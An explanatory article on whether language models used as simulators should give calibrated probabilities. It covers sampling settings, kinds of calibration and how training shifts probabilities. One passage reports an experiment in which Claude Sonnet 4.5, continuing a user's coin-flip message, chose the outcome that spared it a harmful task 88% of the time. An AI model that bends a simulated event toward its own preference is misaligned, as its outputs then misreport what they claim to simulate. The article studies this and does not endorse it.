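# Should language models used as simulators give calibrated probabilities?

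## How a language model turns probabilities into a simulation

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language model can also act as a simulator, which means it imitates a process step by step. Researchers use simulators of this kind to play a character in a game, to fill in a questionnaire as a member of the public might, or to report what happens when someone opens a door in an invented house. Many of the imitated processes are uncertain, so a faithful simulation has to match the probabilities of events as well as the events themselves. Agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, though the word has several senses, depending on which frequencies are meant.

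### Scores, probabilities and draws

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. For any text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If $z_v$ is the score of token *v*, then

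$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its "logprob", and several companies' software reports it.

The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. There is no practical alternative to this method, because no program could list a probability for every possible text. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens.

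To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and draws again. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of its token. This procedure generates each possible text with the probability given by the product rule. A sequence simulated this way is called a rollout.

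Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token every time, is a bad idea for a simulator. Another of Aboulalaâ's examples, a biased coin, shows why. Suppose heads has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding writes "heads" at every toss, even though a hundred heads in a row has a probability of only $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

The scores come from training. Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of existing text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve tasks, which makes it a post-trained model. This further training changes the token probabilities, sometimes by a lot. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained.

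### Temperature and truncation

Software can also change the probabilities after the softmax and before the draw. Suppose a model simulates a town's weather one day at a time and has only four possible tokens: "sun" with a score of 2, "cloud" with 1, "rain" with 0 and "snow" with −1. The first row of the table shows the probabilities softmax gives them.

| Setting | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Snow | Entropy (bits) |
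|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 1.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.66 |
| Temperature 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 1.80 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0% | 1.20 |

The program divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even more likely, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest, and rescales the probabilities that remain. Here sun and cloud together reach only 88.1%, which is less than *p*, so top-p keeps rain and drops snow.

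Entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and, with four outcomes, reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all are equally likely. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is 0.22 between the first row and the second, and only 0.03 between the first and the last. The distance can be this small even when a rare event disappears completely. A simulated year has about twelve days of snow at the first setting and none at the last.

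This truncation method dates from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which found that pure sampling produced text that was less probable than human writing and lower in quality, while methods that sought the most probable words produced text that was too probable and lacked variety. Pure sampling can pick any of the thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Aboulalaâ notes that if these tokens together hold 3% of the total probability, a 500-token passage is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and the rest of the text has to follow from that odd choice. Truncation prevents this at little loss to an essay, but in a simulation it may also remove rare events such as floods and bank failures.

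The person running a simulation does not always control these settings. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1, while DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web product, and other companies do not disclose what their chat products use. Some recent models do not accept these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that setting temperature or top-p in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can return an error.

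### Agents, people and environments

In artificial intelligence, an agent is software that repeatedly takes in observations from its surroundings and acts on them. A language model can be an agent if its output counts as the action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has models play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player says a related word, and the one who doesn't know the secret has to bluff. In the paper's sample prompt, the secret is "industrial revolution" and the other players have said "Factory", "Innovation", "Steam" and "Coal". The researchers then ask whom the model suspects and allow only a player number in reply. The sample reply is "2". They use this question to probe what the model has inferred, but if the reply were a vote, the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" would determine whom the model accuses and,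 over many games, how often it accuses each player.

A model can also simulate a person. *Character-LLM* (2023) describes a line of work in which researchers give a model a short description of someone and have it produce that person's behaviour. This work includes the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues, which use stored memories to produce believable behaviour. Repeated calls to a model can simulate a population. If a researcher asks the model a yes-or-no survey question a thousand times, and "yes" has a probability of 70% each time, about 700 of the simulated respondents will say yes. That 70% comes from the softmax, so a researcher who reports it as public opinion is reporting a token probability. Varying the description of the respondent changes the probability between calls, but the overall share of yes answers is still roughly an average of these probabilities.

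The third use is simulating an environment. The user or another program supplies an action, and the model returns what happens next, as in a text adventure. The weather table is a very small environment.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a chatbot that plays 20 Questions and has to "think of" an object. Unless the program stores an object, for example in hidden notes, none has been chosen. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so if the user asks for the reveal a second time, a new draw may produce a different object.

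Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of the game around this idea, with a rewind button. In one session with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player established that the object was man-made, then asked whether it was relatively small. The answer was yes, and the game ended at a lamp. Tufino then rewound to the same question and sampled the answer sixteen times from the same history. Fourteen were "Yes" and two were "No". Continuing from a "No", the player learned that the object was not fixed in place, carried people and had four wheels, and the game ended at a car.

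Sixteen draws are too few to estimate the probability precisely, since two in sixteen is consistent with anything from about 2% to nearly 40%. The player also asked different questions on the second branch, so the draw alone did not lead to the car. Still, the case shows how one token with a modest probability sent the game down another path, and that probability determines what share of games would take that path.

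### Simulator or predictor?

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus published shortly before ChatGPT, did much to establish the habit of describing language models as simulators. Janus argued that a model trained purely on prediction resembles the laws of physics more than it resembles a person. The laws govern everything that happens, while particular things, some of them with goals, come and go. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. A student's failure on an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics are deficient, and by the same reasoning, an error by one character need not show what the model is capable of. Janus also holds that as a model gets better at prediction, its rollouts should become statistically indistinguishable from the text it learned from.

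*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that it is clearer to ask what a model would predict for the next token than what it would simulate. For example, given a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, a base model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but it presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible. Its output reflects a range of possible authors rather than a single simulated world.

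The essay's other argument is against the claim about frequencies. Suppose a model is altered so that at every step it gives 1% probability to a junk token that never occurs in real text, and once it has produced one, it produces only junk from then on. Its average prediction error on real text rises by only about 0.01 (in natural-log units per token), yet a generated text of a thousand tokens will contain junk with a probability of 99.996%. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee good simulation. The essay grants that a perfect predictor would generate text with exactly the right frequencies, but no real model predicts perfectly.

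Reviews of films that don't exist offer a test of the two descriptions. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* reports that ChatGPT wrote confident reviews of imaginary films when asked for reviews by famously truthful fictional characters. If the model were simulating a truthful character, one might expect the character to admit to never having heard of the film. The next-token account can explain the confident reviews. People online seldom ask about films that don't exist, and people who haven't seen a film seldom reply to say so, so the training text contains many more opinions than admissions of ignorance.

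Some readers who replied to the post defended the simulator view. They suggested that the model may be simulating Spock in a world where the film is real, since a request for a review implies that the reviewer has watched it. That is a reasonable reading of the request, but it chooses the simulated world after the fact to fit the output. The next-token account explains this case better because it gave reason to expect invented reviews beforehand. The example also shows a difference that matters for any simulation, between how often people *write* that they have never heard of a film and how often they have never heard of it.

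janus was writing about pure predictors, but ChatGPT is a post-trained model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend the simulator view to chatbots. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a harmless problem about dice and tails for writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

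The same tilt towards the assistant's preferred task appeared across fifty variants, including some that assigned that task to tails. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side of the coin about 50%.

Nothing in the message suggests that the coin is unfair, so odds of 88 to 1 look clearly wrong as a simulation of a coin. But a token probability is primarily the probability of a piece of text, and the film reviews show that text and the events it describes can have different frequencies. When a language model simulates something uncertain, must its probabilities match the uncertainty?

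## What it can mean for a language model to be calibrated

Weather forecasting gives the simplest case of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on. If $\hat p$ is the forecast, and $Y$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, then for every forecast *q* that the forecaster uses,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = q) = q$$

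*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) starts from a broader definition, in which forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. The formula above applies this definition to sets of events with equal forecasts. Under either definition, knowing that forecasts are calibrated lets you predict how many events will occur, but not which ones.

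### Calibrated but useless

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out, but is no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. We can quantify this with Höltgen's umbrella example. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so carrying one has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. The table applies this rule to three forecasters over a hundred days.

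| Forecasts | Cost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 70 | 0.21 |
| 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | 34 | 0.15 |
| 0% on 70 days, 100% on 30 days, always right | 0 | 0 |

All three are calibrated, and anyone who trusts them can work out the total cost in advance. They differ in how far their forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, which statisticians call sharpness or refinement. Poor calibration and poor sharpness both worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

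Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving larger bins more weight. A model can therefore get a perfect score of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Likewise, in a place where 30% of days are wet, a weather simulator that gives every day a 30% chance of rain produces about the right number of wet days in a year, but no rainy season.

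### Five targets

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to show that the right probability for a word depends on the task. Suppose a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the model has to name the result of a toss. How probable should the word "heads" be? The figures for human text and for the crowd in this table are invented.

| What the probability should match | Probability of "heads" |
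|---|---|
| The next token in human text | 75% |
| The guess most likely to be correct | 100% |
| The chance given in the prompt | 60% |
| The guesses of a crowd | 80% |
| The behaviour of a real coin | 60%, if the prompt is true |

**Human text.** For a token *v* after a text *c*, the target is a ratio of counts:

$$P(v \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of passages that begin with } c \text{ and continue with } v}{\text{number of passages that begin with } c}$$

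Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability in this sense means that a text is typical, whether or not it is correct. To test a model, a researcher can take text the model has not seen, find the places where it gave some token a probability of 20%, and check whether that token came next in about 20% of them. If writers continue this prompt with "heads" three times in four, the right probability is 75%, whatever the prompt says about the coin. As with the film reviews, the frequencies also reflect what writers leave out. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

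**The correctness of an answer.** Now suppose the model has to guess the toss and scores a point if it is right. If it says "heads" with probability *r*, it is right with probability $0.6r + 0.4(1-r)$. That is 52% when *r* is 60%, and 60% when *r* is 100%, so the best policy is to say "heads" every time. Answer-confidence calibration concerns a second number, the confidence that goes with the guess:

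$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Here the confidence should be 60%. An evaluator who treats the token probability as the confidence, which Wagner and Abend regard as a category error, will find the best possible guesser overconfident by 40 points. Evaluators can also infer confidence from a statement such as "I am 60% sure", or from behaviour such as hedging, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable.

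Even the token-based score can differ from the probability that the model writes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. A two-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 50% then scores 50%, although the model writes it only 25% of the time. The paper also requires the confidence and the judgment of correctness to refer to the same answer.

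**A chance stated or implied by the context.** Here the model has to behave like the coin. If the context gives outcomes 1 to *n* the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the model produces them with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, sampling calibration requires

$$\pi_i = p_i \quad \text{for every outcome } i$$

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, describe a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, from which someone draws one without looking. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability was about 50%. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the correct one measures this failure, and here it is about 0.49.

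A model can fail this test even if every answer it gives is possible. In *Certain but not Probable?* by Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model gave valid results for every prompt about chance, such as a number from one to six for a die. But when the prompt asked them to flip a coin, both gave "heads" a probability of almost 100%, and adding the word "fair" hardly changed this. Detecting this fault requires many draws or the token probabilities themselves. Even a hundred draws give only a rough estimate, since a coin with exactly a 60% chance of heads will often land heads anywhere from 50 to 70 times.

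*Heads or Tails* (2025) separates failures that come from the model's distribution from those that come from the sampling rule. Even when the model correctly assigns 60% to heads and 40% to tails, greedy decoding and top-p sampling with *p* at 0.5 both produce heads every time, and a temperature of 0.5 raises heads to 69%. A test of sampling calibration therefore has to include the settings that the simulation will use.

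**A human population.** Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, ask a model to match the people who label a given item. For an item *x* and each possible label *c*, population calibration requires

$$P_{\text{model}}(c \mid x) = \text{share of people who give } x \text{ the label } c$$

They estimate the right-hand side from several people's labels, and their strictest test measures the total variation distance. This test can be run on a single item, whereas testing the rain forecaster requires forecasts for many days. Researchers can also run it separately for each social group.

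If people always made the best guess, they would all say "heads" for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. But Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add randomness to their choices even when asked for a prediction. If 80 in 100 people say "heads", then 80 in 100 simulated people should too, even though "tails" is the worse guess.

**An event in the world.** The last target applies the general definition of calibration to real events. Of the events that a model gives a probability of 60%, about 60% should happen. We can test this by recording the model's forecasts and comparing them with what happens. For the coin, the probability in the prompt is the right one only if the prompt is true. If the prompt calls the coin fair but the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, a simulator of the described coin should give heads 50%, and a forecaster who knows the real coin should give it 60%.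 This target doesn't apply to the door of an invented house, because there is no real door to compare the forecast with.

A single event rarely has one correct probability. In Höltgen's example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics for women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other characteristics might have given her a different figure, and both methods could be calibrated across their patients.

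A model can also give this probability by writing a reported distribution, such as "heads 60%, tails 40%", instead of drawing an outcome. The word "heads" may then be certain to appear, and the model's probability for heads is the number written beside it.

### Strings are not events

So far, each outcome of the coin flip has had only one word. A real model might report heads as "Heads", "It's heads" or "The coin landed on heads", which split the probability of heads between them. Suppose a model gives these strings 35%, 15% and 10%, and gives "Tails" 38% and "It came up tails" 2%. The most likely string is "Tails", but the model reports heads 60% of the time.

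The remedy is to group the outputs by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a function *B* that assigns every output *z* to a class of meaning. For a prompt *x*, the probability of class *k* is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so researchers sample many answers to each question and have another language model reduce each one to a short form, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. They take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models are well calibrated on many question sets. Lovering and colleagues group answers more simply, adding up the probabilities of versions of a colour word that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space.

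Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated for one grouping *B* but not for another, and that the choice of questions also matters. Some outputs are hard to group, such as Wagner and Abend's example of "probably heads". Counting it as heads loses the uncertainty, but a separate class for it wouldn't match any way a coin can land. Long rollouts are even harder to group, since one paragraph may report a dozen events.

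### Chance and ignorance

A coin can have a 60% probability of landing heads because it is biased and known to land heads 60% of the time, or because it has the same face on both sides and the evidence suggests a 60% probability that the face is heads. Researchers call the uncertainty about the first coin aleatoric because it comes from chance, and the uncertainty about the second epistemic because it comes from ignorance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in a language model, aleatoric uncertainty is variability that no further training could remove, while epistemic uncertainty reflects how well the training data has informed the model about a particular prediction.

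The right forecast for a single toss is the same for both coins. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) use a similar pair of coins in *From Predictions to Decisions* to show that you can distinguish the two over longer runs. The ordinary coin has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of landing heads ten times in a row. The trick coin has a 60% probability of doing so, because its first toss determines all the others.

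A simulator needs to represent both kinds of uncertainty, ignorance and chance. If it treats the trick coin as a matter of chance and draws each toss afresh at 60%, more than 99% of its ten-toss rollouts will mix heads and tails, which this coin can't do. The ordinary coin will land the same way on every toss in a rollout if the simulator treats it as a matter of ignorance. A simulated epidemic involves both kinds of uncertainty. The disease's infectiousness may be unknown, but it should stay the same throughout a rollout, while whether one person infects another should be left to chance at each meeting.

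A language model can in principle adjust its probabilities to earlier outcomes because it computes each one from the text so far. It can give the trick coin a 60% chance of heads on the first toss, then 100% or 0% on every later toss, depending on how the first one landed. Early answers in a game of 20 Questions narrow the possible objects in the same way. Testing only single tosses, each in a fresh prompt, would miss a model's failure to make this adjustment.

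Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the difference into a test. They train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same question, and let it see one response while it predicts the other. If the model already knows the right distribution, the peek is of no use. For an answer *y*, they calculate

$$V(y) = P(y)\,\big[P(y \mid \text{the other response was } y) - P(y)\big]$$

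For the ordinary coin, seeing one head leaves the probability of another at 60%, so *V* is 0. For the trick coin, seeing one head raises it to 100%, so *V* is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the model is calibrated on pairs, *V* is the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate, so it measures how much information the model lacks. This matters because a model can pass the ordinary calibration test and still be wrong about every case. If six in ten trick coins have two heads, a model that gives each of them a 60% probability of heads passes the test, although the right probability for each coin is 0% or 100%.

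Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. Höltgen notes that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted roulette well enough for use in casinos. A simulation must likewise treat anything missing from its description of the world as chance.

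### Why one kind of calibration does not bring another

Each kind of calibration compares a different pair of quantities, so a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always answers "heads" with 60% stated confidence is perfectly calibrated in its confidence, but as a simulation of the coin it has a total variation distance of 0.40. A model that answers "heads" 60% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer simulates the coin perfectly, but its stated confidence is far too high.

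Averages can also hide failures. Suppose half the prompts describe a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and half describe one that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that assigns heads a probability of 60% on every prompt is calibrated over the whole collection but wrong by 30 percentage points for each coin. A forecaster who always announces the base rate has the same problem.

The share of a crowd that votes for an answer also isn't the probability that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend cite a survey of American adults in which about 10% said that the Earth is flat. A simulated sample of the public should include these people, but their share doesn't justify giving a flat Earth a probability of 10%. The share can also be lower than the probability that the crowd's answer is correct. If 101 judges each independently have a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of them will give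 the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

In experiments, language models have described distributions more accurately than they sampled from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested eight prompts that asked for one random draw per call, including some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The average distance from the target distribution stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when the prompt asked the model to write out the probabilities or to list a whole set of examples in one answer. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models were good at recognising which bias had produced a set of coin tosses but poor at producing tosses with a given bias. A researcher who checks only whether a model can describe a distribution would therefore miss its failure as a simulator.

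The targets can coincide only under extra conditions. If every writer in the training text had watched a toss of this coin and truthfully reported the result, the frequency of "heads" in the text would approach 60%, and a perfect text predictor would also simulate the coin faithfully. Wagner and Abend argue that ordinary text rarely meets this condition, because writers leave out the obvious, make mistakes and sometimes lie.

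## How training produces calibrated probabilities and how it destroys them

In pretraining, developers minimise a loss that is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Later training changes the text or the loss. Depending on the change, a probability of 60% may stay almost the same or rise to near certainty.

### The loss that rewards matching frequencies

At each position in the training text, the program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and records minus its natural logarithm as the loss. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy. Suppose that "heads" follows a certain prompt in 60% of passages and "tails" in 40%. A model that gives "heads" a probability of *q* has an average loss of

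$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is 0.693 when *q* is 50%, 0.673 at 60% and 0.984 at 90%. At 100% it is infinite, since the model has ruled out something that happens. The minimum is at exactly 60%. In general, if *p* is the distribution of the text and *q* the model's distribution, the cross-entropy is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

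The first term is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the model's excess loss, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

No real model has zero excess loss, but a small excess limits the error in the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws agree. This probability is 52% for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and 100% for a model that always says "heads". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves that a model's collision probability differs from the correct one by at most the square root of the KL divergence, which is the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0025 therefore keeps it within five percentage points. But the excess adds up over a response. At 0.01 per token, a hundred-token response has an excess of 1, and the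 bound then allows any collision probability. The model with the junk token also had an excess loss of about 0.01 per token, and its rollouts went badly wrong.

### Why base models come out calibrated

Low loss on tokens doesn't obviously imply calibration about the meaning of whole answers, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be well calibrated in this sense. Their explanation starts with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that on questions where the model's most common answer makes up 70% of the draws, that answer is right only 60% of the time. An easy way to lower the loss on those questions is to multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by 0.64 and rescale, which reduces the answer's share to 60%. By the formula above, this lowers the loss by about 0.02 per question.

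They consider all adjustments of this type. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every string that expresses the model's top answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where *c* is the model's confidence in that answer and $\tau$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1. It then rescales the probabilities of all strings so that they add up to one. They prove that, for any way of grouping strings into answers, a model is perfectly calibrated about its top answers exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

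The argument then assumes that pretraining leaves few improvements that the network could easily have learned. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible predictor, and it fits how developers work. They watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after this loss starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues offer this as the reason that classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident.

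How easily a model can learn an adjustment depends on whether it can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to answer "Paris" less often it has to change its probabilities from the first token on, even if the sentence begins with "The capital". Before settling on any wording, it therefore has to estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if such estimates are available. The estimates concern the model's own answers, so it can make them without identifying the correct one.

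The paper fully proves only the equivalence between calibration and loss. For the other steps, it proves weaker versions and relies on experiments. The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models trained on rewards, or for chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering and usually can't predict its answer before it starts.

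The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.

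Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. The calibration errors of one model, Qwen3-8B, on the competition problems show the pattern:

| Response style | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

A calibration error of 0.947 is possible only if the model gives nearly the same answer on every draw and is almost always wrong. The base model also answered without reasoning first, but its draws disagreed about as much as its accuracy warranted. Chain-of-thought raised the base model's error and lowered the instruction-tuned model's, so it doesn't harm calibration in every case. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right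 but appeared in well under 100% of draws.

To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well, and the cases with the worst prediction and calibration mostly involved chain-of-thought reasoning.

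The result has limited relevance to simulation because it concerns answer-confidence calibration, measured on the top answer to questions that have a correct answer. It also holds only for questions like those in the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about popular misconceptions, where the text is often wrong. Base models are much less reliable when a prompt specifies the distribution to sample from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the base versions of three models missed the stated distributions by an average total variation distance of about 0.20.

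### What a reward does to a 60/40 split

After pretraining, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, again with cross-entropy loss. They may follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences as a numerical reward, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check of whether an answer is right.

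The standard objective for RLHF is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer *y*, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

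where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is greatest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of a prior, with $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

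For two answers, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives two answers 60% and 40%. The table shows the new probability of the first answer.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Equal rewards | First answer ahead by 0.1 | First answer ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62.4% | 80.3% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 71.2% | 99.6% |
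| 0.01 | 60% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. When the KL penalty is weak, a slight preference for one answer is enough to practically eliminate the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The paper defines collapse as some option's probability falling to zero, and the formula never produces a zero. But a probability above zero can still be far too low for a simulation. In the bottom row, with a reward gap of only 0.1, an event that should happen in 40% of rollouts happens in about one in 33,000.

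Even a perfectly accurate reward has this effect when the outcome is random. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Guessing "heads" then earns 0.2 more on average than guessing "tails". With $\beta$ at 0.05, a model that starts out saying "heads" 60% of the time ends up saying it 98.8% of the time. Its guesses are correct more often, but an accurate simulator of the coin would still say "heads" 60% of the time.

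A right-or-wrong reward also ignores confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, observe that it gives every wrong answer zero whether or not the wrong answers agree, so a model can learn to repeat a single wrong answer and appear as confident in it as in a correct one. In their experiments, though, this training did little damage to calibration. The average calibration error over four question sets rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, and it fell slightly for a Qwen model. The starting models had apparently already been instruction-tuned, which would leave less calibration to lose.

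### What breaks a tie

The column for equal rewards is the same at every value of $\beta$. If a survey respondent could plausibly say yes or no, and raters like both answers equally well, the formula keeps the base model's 60/40 split. Collapse among equally good answers must therefore have another cause.

One candidate is the raters' taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text, for which they cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and find easy to process. They measure familiarity by the base model's own log-probability and write the reward as

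$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

leaving out a noise term that doesn't affect the result. Where the true rewards are equal, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes likely answers likelier, just as a temperature below 1 does.

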